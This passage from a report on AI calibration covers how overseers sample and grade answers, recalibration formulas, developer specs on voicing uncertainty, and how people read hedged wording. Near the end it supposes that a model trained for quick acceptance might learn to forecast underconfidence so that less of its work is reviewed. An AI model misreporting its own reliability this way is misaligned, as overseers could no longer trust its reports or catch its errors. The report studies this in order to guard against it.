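A forecast may also make no difference when missed errors take a very long time to repair. If each took 400 minutes, the overseer would accept only answers with a confidence above 0.9875, and would correctly review the whole batch in all three cases.

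### Measuring the bias instead

The overseer can also grade a random sample before deciding whether to review the rest of the batch. Grading fifty answers takes about four hours. The sample will contain about ten errors if 80% of the answers are right, and about one if 98% are. If the overseer reviews the rest whenever the sample contains at least five errors, they will skip a needed review of the 80% batch less than 2% of the time and do an unneeded review of the 98% batch about 0.3% of the time. A model's forecast would have to be extremely reliable to match those error rates.

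Smaller biases take more grading. Michael and colleagues found an overall accuracy of 79% and a bias of 0.09. The average confidence of a batch is known without any grading, so the uncertainty comes from the accuracy $a$, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ in a sample of $n$ answers. If the sample shows a gap of exactly 0.09, the 95% interval excludes zero when

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{n}} < 0.09,$$

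which takes about 80 graded answers. But when the true gap is 0.09, about half of all samples show a smaller one, so 80 answers detect the bias only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the overseer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.79 \times 0.21}{0.09^2} \approx 160.$$

By the same formula, about 30 answers are enough to detect a gap of 25 points, as on the law school puzzles, where accuracy was 59%. Detecting a 3-point gap at 79% accuracy takes about 1,450. Each domain needs its own sample, so an overseer with 20 domains and a 9-point gap in each would need to grade about 3,200 answers.

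Grading answers takes a modest amount of work for trivia or school science. In other fields, an expert can need days to grade a single answer, or nobody knows the right answer yet. Automatic grading takes less work, but as with the trivia answers, marking errors can make a model look overconfident when it is not. Meyer and colleagues had one model check 100 biographical claims written by another. It marked 20 of them as contradicted by Wikipedia, but a manual check upheld only five. Before the correction, at most 80% of the claims that could be decided counted as right, which would have made the model that wrote them look clearly overconfident. After the correction, 94% counted as right, compared with an average confidence of 91%.

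A model's forecast of its own miscalibration is most valuable where correct answers are hard to get or unknown, but it is also hardest to check there. To show that a model predicts the direction correctly 75% of the time rather than 50%, a researcher needs about 30 domains. With 160 graded answers in each, that is nearly 5,000 answers. The researcher can use only domains where correct answers are available, and a model that forecasts well in those may not do so elsewhere.

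The forecast can still help an overseer decide where to grade first. With time to grade 800 answers, the overseer could measure a bias of 0.09 properly in five of the 20 domains, using the model's forecasts to choose which five. A wrong forecast would waste some grading time but wouldn't lead to a wrong correction. The overseer should choose at least one of the five at random, because a domain where the model wrongly forecasts no bias might otherwise never be checked.

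### Recalibration and changing questions

Graded answers can also be used for recalibration, which means adjusting stated confidence by a rule fitted to answers whose correctness is known. The simplest rule subtracts the measured bias from every confidence. A finer one replaces each level of confidence with the share of graded answers at that level that were right, so that 0.90 might become 0.80 and 0.60 might become 0.55. This requires enough graded answers at every level. A common compromise has two parameters:

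$$\log\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat{c}$ the corrected one. The parameter $\alpha$ raises or lowers all the confidences, and $\beta$ moves them toward or away from one half. The correction in *AIA Forecaster* is the special case where $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1.73.

All of these rules assume that new answers resemble the graded ones. If the bias was $b_{\text{old}}$ on the graded answers and is $b_{\text{new}}$ on the new ones, subtracting the old bias leaves

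$$b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}.$$

The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 10 points on true-or-false questions but underconfident on school science. Subtracting those 10 points from their confidence on school science would make the underconfidence worse, as would a false warning of overconfidence. Training has a similar weakness, since a trained model can repeat confident mistakes in a new domain without lowering its confidence.

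Questions can also become harder within one domain, for example if users who come to trust a system bring it harder problems. Model updates can change calibration too. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 was more underconfident than its predecessors on one dataset, so a correction fitted to an earlier model would have left o3 underconfident there. Meyer and colleagues caution that calibration may transfer poorly to specialized domains and that their results apply only to the versions they tested.

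If reviewers see only the answers below the 0.875 threshold, a rule fitted to their grades may be wrong for the accepted answers. The overseer can avoid this by also sending a small random share of the accepted answers to review.

When the domain changes, a second-order forecast could help if it predicts whether the model's bias will be above or below the bias the overseer already corrects for. Suppose the overseer subtracts 10 points based on the graded questions, but the model's bias in tax law is +4. A forecast that the model will be overconfident in tax law would be correct, but it could lead the overseer to keep or even increase a correction that is already 6 points too large. The useful forecast is that the model will be less overconfident in tax law than on the graded questions.

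### What developers ask of their models

In its published norms, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model that is sincerely 90% sure of its answers, says so, and is right 80% of the time meets the second requirement but not the first. Neither requires the model to predict where its confidence will be wrong.

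OpenAI (2025) gave more detailed guidance in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. As a rule of thumb, models were to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. By default, they were to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only on request. The Spec also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

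When a model should hedge depends on how many points each of the five outcomes is worth, not only on their ranking. Suppose a confident answer scores 2 points if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 1 or −1, and no answer scores 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a confident answer scores $4p - 2$ on average and a hedged one scores $2p - 1$. The confident answer is best when $p$ is above 50% and no answer is best when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer instead scores −4, the model should hedge when $p$ is between 50% and 75%, and if it scores −10, between 50% and 90%.

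The Spec asked for more explicit uncertainty when the stakes are high. This is sensible advice for helping a user, but it means that the same phrase can stand for different probabilities in different domains. Under the penalties above, a model that is 85% sure would hedge on a medical question, where a confident mistake loses 10 points, but not on a trivia question. A reader might conclude that the model is less accurate in medicine. To compare domains, an overseer should therefore ask for a numerical probability, which the Spec allowed.

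OpenAI has since revised the Spec. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October 2026 version is organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

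### How people read a model's confidence

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its wording does not convey its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's implicit confidence, and asked them for the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated.

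People were poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' implicit confidence. On multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the two models were right on only 50% and 55% of the multiple-choice questions. People used to better results could reasonably have expected higher accuracy, much as the German students did with trick questions.

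In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People followed these phrases closely. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them recognize wrong answers. In the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's implicit confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

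However, better estimates did not improve people's decisions. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants knew little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has a better option, such as asking an expert.

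*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured people's behavior rather than their estimates. Bilingual participants saw hard geography questions, each with the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The table combines their choices after strongly worded replies with how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong.

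| Language | People rely on a strongly worded reply | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that are wrong | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues call the product of the two rates the overreliance risk, meaning the chance that someone relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. Multiplying the rates assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones. The product also combines people's choices about geography with models' errors on exams, so it is better for comparing languages than for predicting how often people will be misled. The error rate counts only strongly worded answers and can never be negative, so it is not a signed bias.

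More hedging does not always make readers more careful. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English. But readers tested in both languages were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information.

Hedges are also imprecise. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a model's phrase might express. The average range was 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. A bias of 9 points is smaller than the uncertainty about what a single phrase means, so an overseer who wants to correct for it needs numbers to measure it accurately. Using numbers doesn't make the bias smaller, however, and on multiple-choice questions the models' stated numbers were the worst calibrated of the four signals that Terranova and colleagues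 compared.

### Correcting twice, and warnings that never change

If both the model and the overseer correct for the same bias, the final confidence can be as wrong as the original. Suppose a model would state 0.98 on answers that are right 90% of the time, but it forecasts its overconfidence correctly and states 0.90 instead. An overseer who has read that models are overconfident by about 8 points lowers this to 0.82. That is below the 0.875 threshold from the earlier example, so all 400 answers go to review. Reviewing them takes 33 hours, while repairing the 40 errors would have taken 27.

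In general, let the original bias be $b$. If the model removes a share $m$ of it, and the reader then subtracts an amount equal to a share $r$ of it, the remaining bias is

$$b(1 - m - r).$$

If the model corrects a fraction $m$ of its bias $b$ and the reader corrects a fraction $r$, the bias disappears only when $m + r = 1$. The bias becomes $-b$ if both correct it fully, and stays at $b$ if each leaves the correction to the other. When a reader ignores the model's hedges, as many did in Japanese, $r$ is negative and the reader undoes some or all of the model's correction.

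The overseer can avoid correcting for the same bias twice by having the model report its uncorrected confidence and its forecast of the bias separately, and then deciding who applies the correction. For example, the model might report a confidence of 0.98 and add that such answers tend to be right about 8 percentage points less often than that. If it reported only 0.90, the overseer couldn't tell whether the correction had already been made. The decision also has to be revisited after an update, because the developer may have trained the bias out of the new version while readers still subtract 8 points.

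A general warning can't replace such a forecast. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a guide for designers, recommends a disclaimer on all AI-generated responses, with advice to verify the output. This may help someone who has never used such a system, but readers can't use it to identify which domains need more care, because it is the same in all of them. Suppose a model is overconfident in half of its domains. If a warning appears in 75% of those and 25% of the others, the model is overconfident in 75% of the domains with a warning. If the warning appears in every domain, that share is 50%.

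A model's description of its own calibration can be just as uninformative. *Tip*, a forum post about asking ChatGPT for confidence scores, quotes ChatGPT's answer that its percentages were a heuristic and not a guarantee when asked if it was calibrated. That is probably true in every domain, but overseers can't learn from it whether the percentages are too high or too low.

### Self-reports among other signals

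The best argument for using self-reports is that they can rank answers well even when their general level is wrong, as they did for the search agents. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence models stated with their answers had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. An overseer with time to review 100 of 400 answers could choose the 100 with the lowest confidence without knowing whether the model was uniformly overconfident or underconfident.

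A forecast of direction can also add to other evidence. Suppose overconfidence and underconfidence are equally common, a model's forecasts are right 75% of the time, and a rule based on difficulty is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and both indicate overconfidence, the probability that the model is overconfident is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.80}{0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.20} \approx 0.92.$$

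If the model's forecast relies only on the same information about difficulty as the rule, their agreement adds little evidence, and the probability stays near 80%. Earlier experiments suggest that much of what models can predict about their accuracy comes from this shared information, so 80% is the safer assumption.

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Meyer and colleagues generated three more answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the first. All three agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Averaging this agreement with the model's stated confidence brought no reliable improvement. They recommend using confidence to decide when to verify an answer by outside means.

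The main argument for outside checks is that training shapes a model's account of its own bias, just as it shapes its answers and confidence. OpenAI's release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" after user feedback, to make conversation flow better. The notes also report more accurate answers, so the change in phrasing may have been justified, but a reader cannot tell from the model's wording alone how much of the change reflects better accuracy. A developer could likewise train a model to describe itself as modest or reliable whether or not that was true.

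A forecast of overconfidence leads to more review and a forecast of underconfidence to less, so a model trained to finish work quickly or get its answers accepted might learn to forecast underconfidence. No experiment described here has tested this, but an overseer can guard against it by keeping the decision about how much to review outside the model. In Wang's experiment, an outside rule based on measured scores prevented far more failures in weak domains than showing the model those scores.

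Overseers also have reason to demand more evidence to reduce review than to increase it. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.80 on each of 400 answers, which would normally all go to review, but forecasts that it is underconfident. If 98% of the answers are right, accepting them all saves 28 hours. If only 70% are right, accepting them lets 120 errors through, and repairing those takes 80 hours, 47 more than the review would have taken. Accepting the batch therefore saves time on average only if the forecast is right more than 63% of the time, even if errors do no harm beyond the time needed to repair them. When an error can do irreparable harm, the overseer should grade a sample first.
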